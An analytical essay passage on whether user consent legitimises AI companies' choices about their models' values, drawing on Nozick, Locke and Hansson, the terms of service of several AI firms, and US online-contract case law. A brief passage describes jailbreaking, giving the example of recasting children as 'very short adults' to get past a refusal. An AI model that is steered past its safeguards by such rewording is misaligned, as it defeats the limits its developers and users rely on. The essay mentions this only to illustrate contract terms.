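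Lazar gives a reason to take the slow effects seriously. A language shapes what people can easily say, but nobody controls it. A go-between such as Iago in *Othello* controls what people believe about each other, but can manage only a few relationships at a time. Lazar thinks algorithmic systems combine the reach of a language with the deliberate control of a go-between. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, was able to change Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts, which affected people around the world. This shows that a company can have such power over a social network, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot's habits of speech change how non-users talk or vote.

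### The woman with four suitors

All four ways affect Carla, but being affected by something may not give her a right to a say in it. Nozick imagines a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her decision will matter a great deal to all of them, and perhaps to other women who hope to marry one of the four. Nobody would suggest that she and the men should vote on it, because the decision is hers and the suitors have no right to a share in it.

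Nozick gives several similar examples. The conductor Arturo Toscanini could retire even though the musicians in his orchestra would probably have to take worse jobs. Someone who lends a group a bus for a year can ask for it back even though the group has come to depend on it. Nozick adds that a person with the right to decide should perhaps still consider the effects on others. A company could accept this and train its model to be considerate towards Carla without giving her a vote.

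Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Rights Theory* (2016) gives an example in which the suitor loses much more. Steve loves Gjertrud, but she chooses Robert for his looks and intelligence, and Steve later dies miserable and alone. It would still be strange to make the couple compensate him or pay for plastic surgery so he could attract someone else.

Ordinary competition works the same way. If a better bakery opens across the road, the old baker may lose his business, but his rival has not wronged him. Nozick distinguishes getting in someone's way by being a more attractive partner from making that person worse off directly, for example by stealing. Carla loses the flat to competition if it goes to an applicant with a higher salary.

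### Which effects cross a right

In all of Nozick's examples, somebody already has the right to decide, so they do not show that an AI company has a similar right over everything its model does to Carla.

Users most clearly lack the authority to consent for someone else when the assistant acts on that person's property or accounts. If the assistant deletes Carla's photographs, it destroys something that belongs to her, and her cousin can't authorise that any more than he could sell her car.

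Carla's claims over content about her are more mixed. She cannot forbid people to write rude poems about her, with or without a chatbot's help, but she has a strong claim against a fake sexual image of her or a report that invents a criminal conviction. The company has discretion over cases in between, such as jokes about private people, and Carla may dislike its choices without having a right to different ones.

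Decisions are the hardest to classify. A landlord does not wrong Carla by preferring a richer tenant, but he would wrong her if the chatbot had marked her down for her race. Marking her down for an employment gap falls somewhere in between. Carla can try another letting agent if one distrusts gaps, but if every agent in town uses the same chatbot, she may be marked down everywhere, although none of the agents chose to distrust gaps. Nozick would probably say that this makes no difference, because he thinks nobody can legitimately complain about the accumulated effects of people's rightful choices. Stone and Mittelstadt's view seems better here. A man rejected by one woman can propose to another, who will judge him by her own taste, but each new agent would judge Carla by the same company's standards.

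Slow effects are the least likely to violate an individual's rights. Nobody has a right to have English stay the same, and novelists, advertisers and teenagers change it without asking. Lazar's appeal to collective self-determination still applies, but that complaint belongs to the whole community. If he is right, Carla could not solve the problem by consenting for herself, because the company would still hold the power to decide.

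The company needs Carla's permission only if its choice infringes one of her rights, and in that case Ana cannot give permission for her. The users' agreement therefore does very little to make the choice legitimate with respect to people who never agreed.

### If every risk needed consent

The company often cannot know in advance whose rights it will infringe. Suppose that once in every million applications, the chatbot confuses an applicant with someone who has a record of not paying rent. If letting agents submit three million applications a year, about three people a year will wrongly be denied a flat, but nobody can tell beforehand who they will be.

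If the company needed consent from everyone it put at risk, one applicant could stop it by refusing. The same rule would ban driving, since every driver puts strangers in some danger. Locke saw a similar problem in politics, where he thought illness, business and differences of opinion made it almost impossible to get everyone to agree to each decision. He concluded that members of a community have to accept majority rule. But his argument is about people who have joined a community, and strangers on a road may not have joined one together.

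Nozick admits that risk is a serious problem for any theory of natural rights, including his own. Killing a passer-by violates her rights, but a railway creates some risk of killing her. Playing Russian roulette on her could create the same risk if the gun had enough empty chambers. People allow the railway and forbid the game because they think trains are worth the danger. Without a government, nobody would have the authority to make that judgement for everyone.

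One solution would be to forbid actions whose expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, exceeds a set limit. Nozick finds it difficult to see where a believer in natural rights could put the limit, because in that tradition stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £10,000 is also an expected loss of a penny, so a limit low enough to forbid the theft would forbid many ordinary activities too.

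Small risks also add up. A hundred companies might each create a danger too slight to worry anyone, even if the combined danger is frightening. Nozick points out that no single company would then be responsible for the fear, and that banning every company's contribution would be stricter than necessary.

### Paying for the risk

Nozick sets out three ways to treat an act that might cross someone's boundaries, meaning the limits that her rights set on what others may do to her:

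- forbid it, even if the person responsible pays for any damage or turns out to cause none;
- allow it if he compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses; or
- allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk.

If the company had to compensate the three applicants who lost flats, it would first have to find them. They might never learn why the letting agent turned them down, so the company would need records of what the chatbot had said and a way for applicants to challenge it. If it instead had to compensate all three million people at risk, and each lost flat was worth £2,000, it would owe each person a fifth of a penny. Nozick notes that people could pool such payments to compensate the victims in full.

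He thinks someone may cross a boundary without prior consent and compensate the person afterwards only if consent is impossible or very costly to obtain. That might excuse a company that cannot identify the people its model will affect, but the letting agent has Carla's email address and could ask her before using the chatbot.

The amount of compensation also matters. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to make the victim glad the act happened, from market compensation, which is what she would have negotiated beforehand. A company that paid Carla only full compensation would keep nearly all the gains from a deal she never had the chance to negotiate.

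Some acts also frighten people even when they know they will be compensated. A man who learns that someone may break his arm, and will then pay him $500 more than would make up for the injury, will probably still be afraid. Nozick thinks this fear is a reason to prohibit such acts outright. He also mentions injuries that no payment can make up for, and people who cannot afford to pay for the damage they cause. A company might easily pay for Carla's lost flat, but not for a disaster that ruined a country.

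### A fair exchange of risks

Nozick describes a different approach from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each person gets something in return. A driver endangers others on the road but accepts the same danger from them, and all of them would prefer this to a ban on driving.

Fried's argument depends on what people would agree to, so it has the weaknesses of hypothetical consent. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson relies less on such consent. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and argues that overriding it is acceptable only when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, so traffic can meet this condition even if she never agreed to its risks.

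Hansson's condition would require an AI company to do more than compensate people. The company would have to show that Carla gains from the practice that endangers her, not only that letting agents save time and the company earns money. Perhaps faster checks lower tenants' fees, or she can use a chatbot herself to find flats and write applications. But the exchange would be unfair if the errors fell mostly on people with unusual work histories while everyone else enjoyed the lower fees. The company would then have to reduce the errors or share the benefits differently, even if it promptly compensated every applicant who complained.

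### The call for public buy-in

Critics of the AI industry make a similar argument about much larger risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* accuses technology companies of pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, released a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last at least until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable.

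The signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total at more than 50,000. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement is a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one campaigners proposed in 2023.

The case for asking the public is strongest if superintelligence could cause human extinction, a possibility the institute raises. Extinction would kill Carla whether or not Ana had accepted the terms. Nozick's alternatives to consent would also fail, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, and an exchange of risks that killed everyone could hardly have benefited anyone. So even someone who thinks the suitors deserve no vote could object to this risk.

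A developer could reply that harm is unlikely enough to count as a normal risk, like the risk from trains. This is largely a dispute about probability, which agreement among scientists would help settle. But the developer has an interest in a low estimate, so it should not be the only judge of a matter this serious.

Another reply is that steam and electricity also transformed society without a worldwide vote. This is a good answer to anyone who wants public approval for every new technology. It is less persuasive when the risk is extinction, because people could learn from a boiler explosion and build safer boilers, but nobody would be left after an extinction to correct the mistake.

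A ban also affects people who never agreed to it. If superintelligence would have cured a disease, patients might die while the public decides. The institute says existing kinds of AI tools could help solve major problems without superintelligence. If so, the ban would harm patients much less, but neither side can be sure which cures would need superintelligence.

It is also unclear what would count as public buy-in. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites polling in which 64% of people wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Those figures suggest that developers currently lack public approval. But even if 64% later favoured development, they would not have consented for the other 36%.

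Public buy-in makes more sense as a demand for a democratic decision than for everyone's consent. In Locke's terms, a majority can decide for a community whose members have agreed to be part of it. But the world has not formed such a community, and a superintelligence built in California could endanger people in Kenya. If only Americans voted to allow it, Kenyans, like Carla, would bear a risk that other people had accepted for them.

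## What AI companies' terms ask users to accept

The terms that Ana accepted are fictional, and what real users accept depends on which company's AI they use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT for people outside Europe, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) now cover Grok, the chatbot that xAI developed. The American version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) covers Gemini. DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, covers its chatbot in its *Terms of Use* (2026).

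None of these five contracts asks users to accept the values that the company trains its model to follow. They deal mainly with how users must behave, what the company may do with their data and who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

### Agreeing by using the service

Most of these companies treat use of their services as agreement, rather than relying on a click on "I agree" like Ana's. OpenAI's contract begins with "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms", and Anthropic treats access to its services in the same way. Only DeepSeek describes agreement as clicking a button or ticking a box, and even DeepSeek counts continued use as acceptance when it changes the terms later. Courts treat terms that people accept by clicking ("clickwrap") differently from terms that people supposedly accept by using a site ("browsewrap").

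Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, people form a contract when they confirm that they accept the terms or when they "otherwise use the Services". The European edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bound people who agreed to it and, "in the absence of such agreement", people who used Claude. With that phrase, Anthropic acknowledged that someone can use the service without agreeing. Simmons made the same point about Locke's traveller on the highway. The phrase may still be sensible legal drafting, since it gives the company a second argument if the first one fails.

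Google's general terms apply to anyone who uses its services, "whether you're signed in to a Google Account or not". Its *List of services & service-specific additional terms* includes Gemini along with Maps, Translate, Fitbit and dozens of others. A woman who looks up a bus route on Maps therefore accepts the same general terms as someone who asks Gemini for marriage advice, so her agreement is very little evidence of what she thinks of Gemini.

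Meta also treats use as agreement to its AI terms. *Meta AI Labeling Policy* (2026), by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a Meta help page: "By using this service, you agree to Meta's AI terms". According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta's general terms add that these AI terms "also apply" to anyone who uses its AI features. Someone who joined Facebook to see family photographs could therefore accept a second contract by trying an AI feature.

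The other five companies' contracts differ mostly in their procedures:

| Company | How users agree | Policies users must follow | Whether answers express the company's views | Notice of new terms | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By use | Usage Policies; Sharing & Publication Policy | Some may not | 30 days if the change materially harms users; otherwise only posting online | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
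| Anthropic | By access | Acceptable Use Policy; Supported Regions Policy | Some may not | Posting online or other notice | Courts in San Francisco |
| SpaceXSI | By acceptance or use | Acceptable Use Policy | Some may not | A new date at the top of the page | Courts in two Texas counties |
| Google | By use, signed in or not | Terms for each service; Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Not addressed | Reasonable notice of material changes, with exceptions | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
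| DeepSeek | By click or tick box | Terms for particular functions | Never | An announcement | Chinese courts |

### The clauses closest to values

A company could cite its rules against bypassing safeguards as evidence that users consent to its values. OpenAI's users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic has a similar rule. Google forbids "jailbreaking" and "adversarial prompting", which both mean wording a request to defeat a model's restrictions. If Gemini refused to write Ana's shoplifting story and she asked again, replacing the children with two "very short adults", she might break this rule.

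Users promise not to circumvent some of the restrictions, but that promise doesn't give the company a right to choose them. Similarly, a museum visitor who agrees to stay behind a rope has no part in deciding where the curators put it.

The companies also distance themselves from what their models write. OpenAI's users agree that ChatGPT may produce offensive answers that do not represent "OpenAI's views". Anthropic and SpaceXSI have similar clauses, and DeepSeek says its chatbot's answers do not represent its opinions "in any event". These clauses are reasonable because a model can make mistakes, and it can write a speech for either side of a debate. But the companies still choose how their models are trained to respond. The tobacco company's business plan is not OpenAI's opinion about smoking, but OpenAI decided to train ChatGPT to write it without a lecture.

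Another candidate is the clause, found in all five contracts, under which users take the service "as is". A company could argue that its model's values are part of the service, so anyone who accepts the service as it is accepts the values too. This is a fair reading for the answers Ana gets today, but it doesn't extend to answers the company has yet to shape, because accepting something as is means accepting its current condition, not changes the seller makes later.

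For future decisions, the company would have to rely on its right to change the service. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both "reserve the right to modify" their services, and OpenAI's contract allows it to update its own. People reserve rights they believe they already have, whereas consent gives someone a right she lacked. In these clauses, the companies put in writing the reply that a business is free to change its own product, and they tell users about this discretion without asking them to grant it.

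Broad phrases that let a company add rules later don't seem to make users accept a model's values either. OpenAI's users must comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you", and a lawyer might argue that this includes the Model Spec, which OpenAI has made available. But the Model Spec describes how a model should answer, so it is hard to see how a user could comply with it. Ana can't obey an instruction to write a business plan without moralising, because she is the one asking for the plan.

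A few passages mention, in very general language, what the companies want from their models. OpenAI is working to make its services more "safe, and beneficial", and SpaceXSI takes measures to limit "undesirable" training data and outputs. DeepSeek links to a separate explanation of how it trains its models. Ana can't learn from any of this what the chatbot will do with her shoplifting story.

### What users can refuse

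The contracts let users refuse some terms and still use the service. At OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, users can stop the company from training models on their conversations, although Anthropic still uses conversations that it flags for safety review or that users send as feedback. SpaceXSI gives the same choice to people who log in but, where the law permits, claims full rights over the data of people who don't.

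OpenAI's users can also opt out of arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. They have 30 days after opening an account, and another 30 after any change to the arbitration rules. If they reject a change, the last version they accepted still applies.

This is close to what Simmons asked for. The user has a deadline and a known way to object, and she can object without giving up anything else. The procedure also shows that a company can offer this to a very large number of people. No contract offers anything like it for the model's values. That would be harder, because keeping an old model for one user costs much more than keeping an old arbitration clause for her. But many values concern defaults that a company could let each user set for herself, and the comparison with arbitration clauses is fair for those.

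### Changing the terms and changing the model

Companies usually have to give notice when they change their terms. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes that "materially adversely impact" users. Google promises reasonable notice of material changes unless it is launching a new feature or dealing with something urgent. SpaceXSI promises only to update the date at the top of the page, so users would have to keep checking it to learn that there were new terms to accept or reject. For all five companies, the only way to reject new terms in general is to stop using the service.

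A company can change its model's values without changing its terms. OpenAI's promise of 30 days' notice covers changes to the contract but not to the model. Anthropic may modify its services "at any time without notice to you". DeepSeek promises to tell users promptly about changes to the service that may greatly affect their rights, but a change in how the model handles stories about shoplifting probably wouldn't qualify. Google's promise is the most generous, because it covers material changes that harm people's use of the service itself, but Google would presumably decide which changes are material.

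Most of these companies have therefore not promised to send an email like the one Ana received about children in stories. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both give at least 30 days' notice before they raise subscription prices, so that subscribers can cancel first.

OpenAI's current terms took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* reports finding the same text on 5 and 21 October. OpenAI made any changes to its models' behaviour in those months under the same contract. Outside groups that monitor terms can do little about this, because when a company retrains its model without editing its terms, they have no new text to compare with the old. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that Facebook dropped a statement limiting what identifying information from people's exchanges with its AI it would share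 with third parties. The archive could report that change because Facebook had edited a document.

The company can also change. People who accepted xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) made an agreement with a firm called xAI. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective that April, named X.AI LLC, and the terms of October 2026 name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI and Anthropic may transfer their contracts to anyone, but users may not transfer theirs. If accepting the terms gave a company the right to choose a chatbot's values, that right could pass to an owner users had never heard of. Few people would think that a patient's consent to an operation allows her surgeon to sell the job to another surgeon.

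### People the contracts mention but do not include

These contracts include rules that affect people who are not parties to them, such as Carla. OpenAI's terms forbid users from using answers about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as decisions about housing. A letting agent who used his personal ChatGPT account to judge Carla's rental application would be breaking his contract. DeepSeek allows such uses if a human reviews the answer, and it makes the user liable for the consequences.

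These rules may help Carla, but the contracts give her no way to enforce them. Google says its terms create no rights for outsiders, "even if others benefit". The outsiders OpenAI names as possible beneficiaries of part of its contract are its own affiliates, suppliers and distributors, and that part limits what they might have to pay.

SpaceXSI's contract comes closest to having users consent for other people. A user who uploads someone's image, likeness or voice grants the company broad rights to use it and guarantees that he has the necessary consents. If a man uploads a photograph of his former girlfriend without asking her, the guarantee lets SpaceXSI blame him, but she still hasn't consented.

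### The behaviour documents

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec contain the values that the contracts leave out, but neither company makes its document part of the contract. Anthropic's terms page links to the constitution only at the bottom, in a list of pages about the company. The usage policy is in a different list, headed "Terms and policies".

Both contracts also limit the whole agreement to the terms and whatever the terms expressly incorporate. Ana has therefore not accepted the Model Spec, and OpenAI has not promised her that ChatGPT will follow it. If ChatGPT breaks one of the Spec's rules by lecturing her about tobacco, she can complain, but she will have trouble pointing to a term of the contract that OpenAI broke.

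That may be one reason companies leave these documents out of their terms. OpenAI's models don't always follow the Model Spec, so a company that turned such a document into a contractual promise would risk breaking it every day. The company could more credibly claim that users had agreed to its values, but users might be able to sue when its models didn't follow them.

Each company seeks approval of its document, though it doesn't ask users to sign anything. Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to endorse the constitution as its own, and has asked Claude models for comments on it. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude on the text, so it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the text is right. Even a sincere endorsement from Claude would not substitute for Ana's, just as journalists' support for their newspaper's editorial line doesn't commit its readers to it.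 In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to favour conduct that a wide range of people who disagree about values could reasonably accept, which is a form of hypothetical consent.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and revised parts of the Model Spec in response. This is more than most companies have done, and it probably made the document better. But OpenAI decided which of the respondents' opinions to act on.

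### When a business builds on a model

Many people use a model through a product that another business has built on it. The business accepts a contract with the AI company, while its customers accept the business's own terms or none.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind a business from the day it electronically consents or the day it first uses the service, whichever comes first. Anthropic states that these services are "not for consumer use" and refers consumers to its other terms. But an airline might build an assistant on Claude for its passengers. A passenger who asks the assistant about her luggage makes no agreement with Anthropic by doing so, though Anthropic's training affects the answer she gets.

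The other companies have similar arrangements. DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) apply to developers who make applications for their own organisations or for "end users". A developer who accepts Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* must follow Google's Prohibited Use Policy when offering an application to the public. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) mention a customer's end users in a clause on when OpenAI will cover the customer's legal costs over copyright and similar claims. Under that clause, coverage can depend on what the end users knew or should have known, but not on what they accepted.

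Customers may not realise that a second company is involved. Meta tells people that businesses they contact "may use AI from Meta" to answer them. A man who messages a furniture shop about a late sofa might get a reply from Meta's model. Meta adds that it may use his messages and feedback to improve its AI, and lists a command he can type to delete the conversation. This information is on Meta's website, but he is unlikely to look there unless he suspects that Meta is involved.

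The terms for the same chatbot can also depend on where people use it. SpaceXSI's terms cover Grok's own website and app, but people who use Grok on the social network X are under X's terms.

A user can come under a different contract without doing anything. If Ben, for example, opened a ChatGPT account with his work email address, OpenAI may move it into his employer's business account after giving him notice. An administrator could then read his conversations or close the account. His employer's agreement would now decide much of what happens to him, regardless of what he accepted when he signed up. Nobody asks him to approve the model's values, either when he signs up or when his account is moved.

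### Studies of AI terms and attempts to replace them

Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, mapped the terms of a range of AI providers in early 2023 for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. They found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines and social networks, although their systems produce content instead of hosting what other people post. The study was a pilot, and companies have since rewritten their terms, but its main finding still fits the current contracts, in which users are responsible for what the model writes and the company disowns the opinions in it.

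This creates a problem for any company that wants to rely on consent. Its contract treats the company as having no part in the model's answers, while its behaviour document explains at length how the company shaped them. Users who read only the contract would have little reason to think there were any values to accept.

Other researchers would replace the standard contract. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Shelby and Ma (2023) object that companies write terms of service alone and offer them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. They propose that a company instead draw up agreements with the people its system affects. Those people could refuse particular uses of AI and report harms. When something went wrong, the company would have to disclose it and take responsibility, through a kind of mediation borrowed from medical law. The researchers explored the idea in a workshop with a South African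 start-up that uses AI to help people report gender-based violence.

Such an agreement would come much nearer to consent than any of the five contracts. People would know that they were deciding how the system should behave, and they could object without having to leave. Carla might take part too, since the invitation goes to people the system affects, not only to customers. A start-up can negotiate with a few dozen people who know the problem well, but if OpenAI did the same, nearly all of ChatGPT's users would still receive terms somebody else had negotiated. They would need a reason to accept those negotiators as their representatives, and using ChatGPT would not provide one.

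## What courts count as agreement to online terms

Most AI companies' contracts treat use of the service as agreement, but if a user sues and the company tries to enforce its terms, a court has to decide whether she agreed to them. The leading American rulings concern ordinary websites and apps. In most of them, a customer sued and the company replied that the customer had accepted a clause sending disputes to arbitration.

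In these cases, judges apply American contract law's objective theory of assent, under which a person agrees if a reasonable observer would take her words or conduct as agreement, whatever she was privately thinking. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that even if twenty bishops proved that a party had meant something unusual by his words, the law would hold him to their usual meaning. The theory protects people who rely on what others say and do. For example, a builder with a signed order for a new roof can buy the tiles without worrying that the customer secretly didn't mean to agree.

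People can agree through conduct as well as words. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a person's conduct shows agreement only if she means to do the act and knows, or "has reason to know", that the other party may take it as agreement. Because having reason to know is enough, this test is easier to meet than Raz's, under which the park visitor consents only if she believes that walking in will bind her.

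### From Netscape to JustAnswer

Courts apply the objective theory to websites with a two-part test. The company must give reasonably conspicuous notice that there are terms, and the user must do something that clearly shows agreement to them.

The test goes back to *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York. Netscape invited visitors to its website to click a button to download a free program called SmartDownload. It mentioned the licence terms only further down the page, so visitors had to scroll past the button to see them. Several users later sued, alleging that the program secretly sent Netscape information about their downloads. The court held that they had not agreed to the licence, because clicking a download button doesn't signal agreement unless the company has made clear that it will. The same users had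 accepted a licence for Netscape's browser, which they could not install without clicking "Yes".

Uber did better in *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), a Second Circuit case. Spencer Meyer signed up on his phone, took ten rides and then sued over alleged price-fixing. Uber had stated in small print below the "Register" button that anyone creating an account agreed to its terms, and had linked to them in blue, underlined text. Meyer did not recall seeing the link and had not read the terms. The court held that he had agreed to them anyway, because the screen was uncluttered, the sentence was next to the button, and a reasonable smartphone user knows that blue, underlined text is a link. The court acknowledged that many users may not bother to read the terms, but called that "the choice the user makes".

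Uber's screen was what lawyers call a sign-in wrap, which is neither clickwrap nor browsewrap. Meyer had to click a button, but the button was for opening an account, and the court accepted that his agreement to the terms was not express.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has been stricter. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), two women who had visited websites offering free samples and gift cards sued over unwanted marketing calls and texts. The websites had a line of tiny grey text, just above a large green "continue" button, that began "I understand and agree". The court decided that the women had not agreed to the terms, because the line was barely legible, its links were the same grey as the other words, and the company had not explained that pressing the button would count as acceptance. Companies control the design of their websites, so the court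 put the burden on them to make the terms noticeable.

JustAnswer, a website where people pay experts to answer questions, lost for similar reasons in the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). Its customers paid between $1 and $5 for an answer, which under the terms also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Some saw a payment page with a box already ticked beside the words "I agree". The court found that none of the customers in the appeal had accepted the terms. Some had been shown a notice that was too hard to see, and JustAnswer had not told others which action would count as agreement. The court cited its earlier ruling on ClassPass, whose claim that a user had agreed failed because it had written "By signing up you agree" near a button labelled "Continue".

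Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the JustAnswer opinion, also wrote a separate one criticising the rule he had just applied. He thought the court had been wrong to require websites to spell out which act would count as agreement. He has a point, since a customer may understand what a button does without a sentence explaining it. But the stricter rule gives companies a reason to include that sentence, which is easy to write.

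Under either approach, a company only has to make users aware that terms exist. If Ana sees a clear link to a contract and clicks "I agree", a court will usually hold her to clauses she never read. She can therefore meet the legal test without the knowledge that valid consent requires.

### New terms by email

Two rulings from 2026 involved emails similar to the one Ana received about new terms from 1 March. Tile, which makes tracking devices for keys and luggage, emailed all its account holders in October 2023 to announce updated terms, including a new arbitration clause. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*, the Ninth Circuit (2026) considered whether the email bound customers who had joined under earlier terms, and it accepted the change, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*. Tile had told customers that continuing to use its apps after a date in November would count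 as agreement, but it made an exception for people who visited its website only to read the new terms. That exception removes part of the problem Ana would face if she logged in just to download her old conversations.

Thermo Fisher, a scientific equipment company, tried something similar with its staff. It sent Scott Rickes four emails about an arbitration agreement that employees would be treated as accepting unless they opted out within 45 days. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the company had no record of him opening the emails, and that he said he received many at work. He kept working there and later sued for age discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that he had not agreed to arbitration, because "silence alone does not constitute assent". Duane Morris' *You've Got Email* (2026) adds that the court refused to treat his continued employment as consent.

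Neither ruling is binding precedent, but together they suggest that continued use or silence can count as agreement when the person had proper notice. That is close to Simmons's view of the board meeting. The courts are less demanding than Simmons, though, since they don't ask whether Ana could object to a new policy and remain a user. Ben is in much the same position as Rickes if he never opens his employer's emails about the chatbot. If he does open them, a court might hold him to the terms even though he could lose his job for refusing.

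*Baker v. Yahoo*, which a federal court in New York decided on 26 August 2026, combined clicking and continued use. Six people sued Yahoo, alleging that its advertising technology had collected information about them on other companies' websites without their consent. Five had active Yahoo accounts, and Yahoo asked the court to send their claims to arbitration. Mondaq describes how the court found that they had agreed:

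- People who opened accounts after Yahoo introduced its arbitration clause in 2018 had clicked "Continue" on the sign-up screen. They argued that this was not like ticking a box, but the court followed the reasoning about Uber's "Register" button.
- People with older accounts had clicked "I Accept" or "Agree" on a pop-up notice about the 2018 terms.
- The people with older accounts had also kept using Yahoo after it emailed them new terms in March 2025, with a statement that continued use would count as acceptance.

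The court treated the continued use as a second act of agreement. This is weaker support for browsewrap than it may appear, because Yahoo could also point to a click by each of the five. The court therefore did not have to decide whether someone who had only received an email and kept using the service had agreed.

Yahoo's terms also left it to an arbitrator to decide which disputes belonged in arbitration. The five had opened accounts with Yahoo, but their complaint was about tracking elsewhere on the internet. Because they had accepted the terms, an arbitrator would decide whether the arbitration clause covered that complaint.

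A click can count as agreement even when the user is trying to do something else. In *Alba v. Harbor Freight*, a federal court in California held in July 2026 that a click on a shop's cookie banner was also agreement to the shop's terms. Goldman (2026) warns in *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration* that shoppers could accept a contract while refusing to be tracked, which Simmons would be unlikely to call consent.

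These rules matter for AI partly because companies can use them to get new permissions from existing customers. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* reports that companies have quietly changed their terms so they can train models on more of their users' data, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has raised concerns about the practice.

### Blanket assent

Courts know that hardly anyone reads these contracts. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the best-known explanation of why they might bind people anyway. He thought that a customer who signs a standard form agrees to the few terms the parties have bargained over and to the general type of deal. She also gives "blanket assent" to the remaining terms, as long as they are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine what she bargained for. Someone who buys a sofa agrees to the model,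 the price and the delivery date. She can also be bound by a routine clause about late payment, but not by one that lets the shop deliver a different sofa.

People do agree in the way Llewellyn describes, as when a diner orders the set menu. Agreeing this way also saves a great deal of time, since Ana can get her recipe without negotiating every clause with every company she deals with.

An AI company could argue that the same blanket consent covers its model's values. Ana asked for a general-purpose chatbot, which will always have some defaults and refusals. The argument seems right for a refusal to help with a bomb, and perhaps for either way of handling the shoplifting story. But her consent would not cover a chatbot that the company advertised as politically neutral and secretly trained to favour one party, because that would undermine the deal she thought she was making.

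But the account makes Ana's assent depend on whether the terms are reasonable, and somebody else judges that. This resembles Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts. If a clause binds Ana because it is reasonable, her assent adds little, and if it is unreasonable, her assent doesn't cover it. Llewellyn could answer that Ana chose to deal with this company, so her assent at least explains why she is bound by its reasonable terms and not a competitor's. That lets the company fill gaps in one transaction, which is much less than a continuing right over everyone's chatbot.

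The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin attacks this approach in *Boilerplate* (2013). She thinks lawyers have gradually weakened the idea of agreement from actual consent to an outward sign of consent, and then to a notice that people could have read. In Radin's view, a customer who doesn't know she is giving up her right to sue does not consent to giving it up, and calling her ignorance "blanket assent" only disguises the lack of consent.

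Radin also objects on political grounds. Legislatures give people rights, such as the right to a jury trial, and a company can remove the same right from millions of customers with one form, which then works like a private law that nobody voted for. Radin would consider how important the right is, how good the consent was and how many people lose the right. A clause that might be harmless in one contract could therefore be unacceptable in a contract that covers most of a country.

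The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar replied in a review that companies' standard terms can benefit customers by keeping prices down, and that mandatory legal rules may serve them worse. This is a reasonable defence of many clauses, especially where customers care more about price than about suing, but it does not show that the customers agreed. Radin's political objection fits arbitration clauses better than it fits a chatbot's values, because Ana has no legal right to a story about shoplifting that the company could take away. Her point about scale still applies, since a company that changes its model changes it for millions of people at once.

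### Terms that courts will not enforce

Even when a user has clearly agreed to a clause, a court may refuse to enforce it if it is unconscionable, which roughly means that the company obtained it unfairly and its content is also unfair. The classic American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). A shop in Washington sold furniture on credit under terms that, if a customer missed a payment, let it repossess everything she was still paying for, including items bought years earlier. The appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce a contract when one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other.

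In California courts, the harsher a clause is, the less evidence of unfair pressure a customer needs to defeat it. In 2007, a federal judge applied California law to a dispute over Second Life, an online virtual world whose owner had closed a player's account and taken his virtual land. The player had clicked to accept the terms, but the judge found the arbitration clause unconscionable, partly because the owner had kept so much power for itself.

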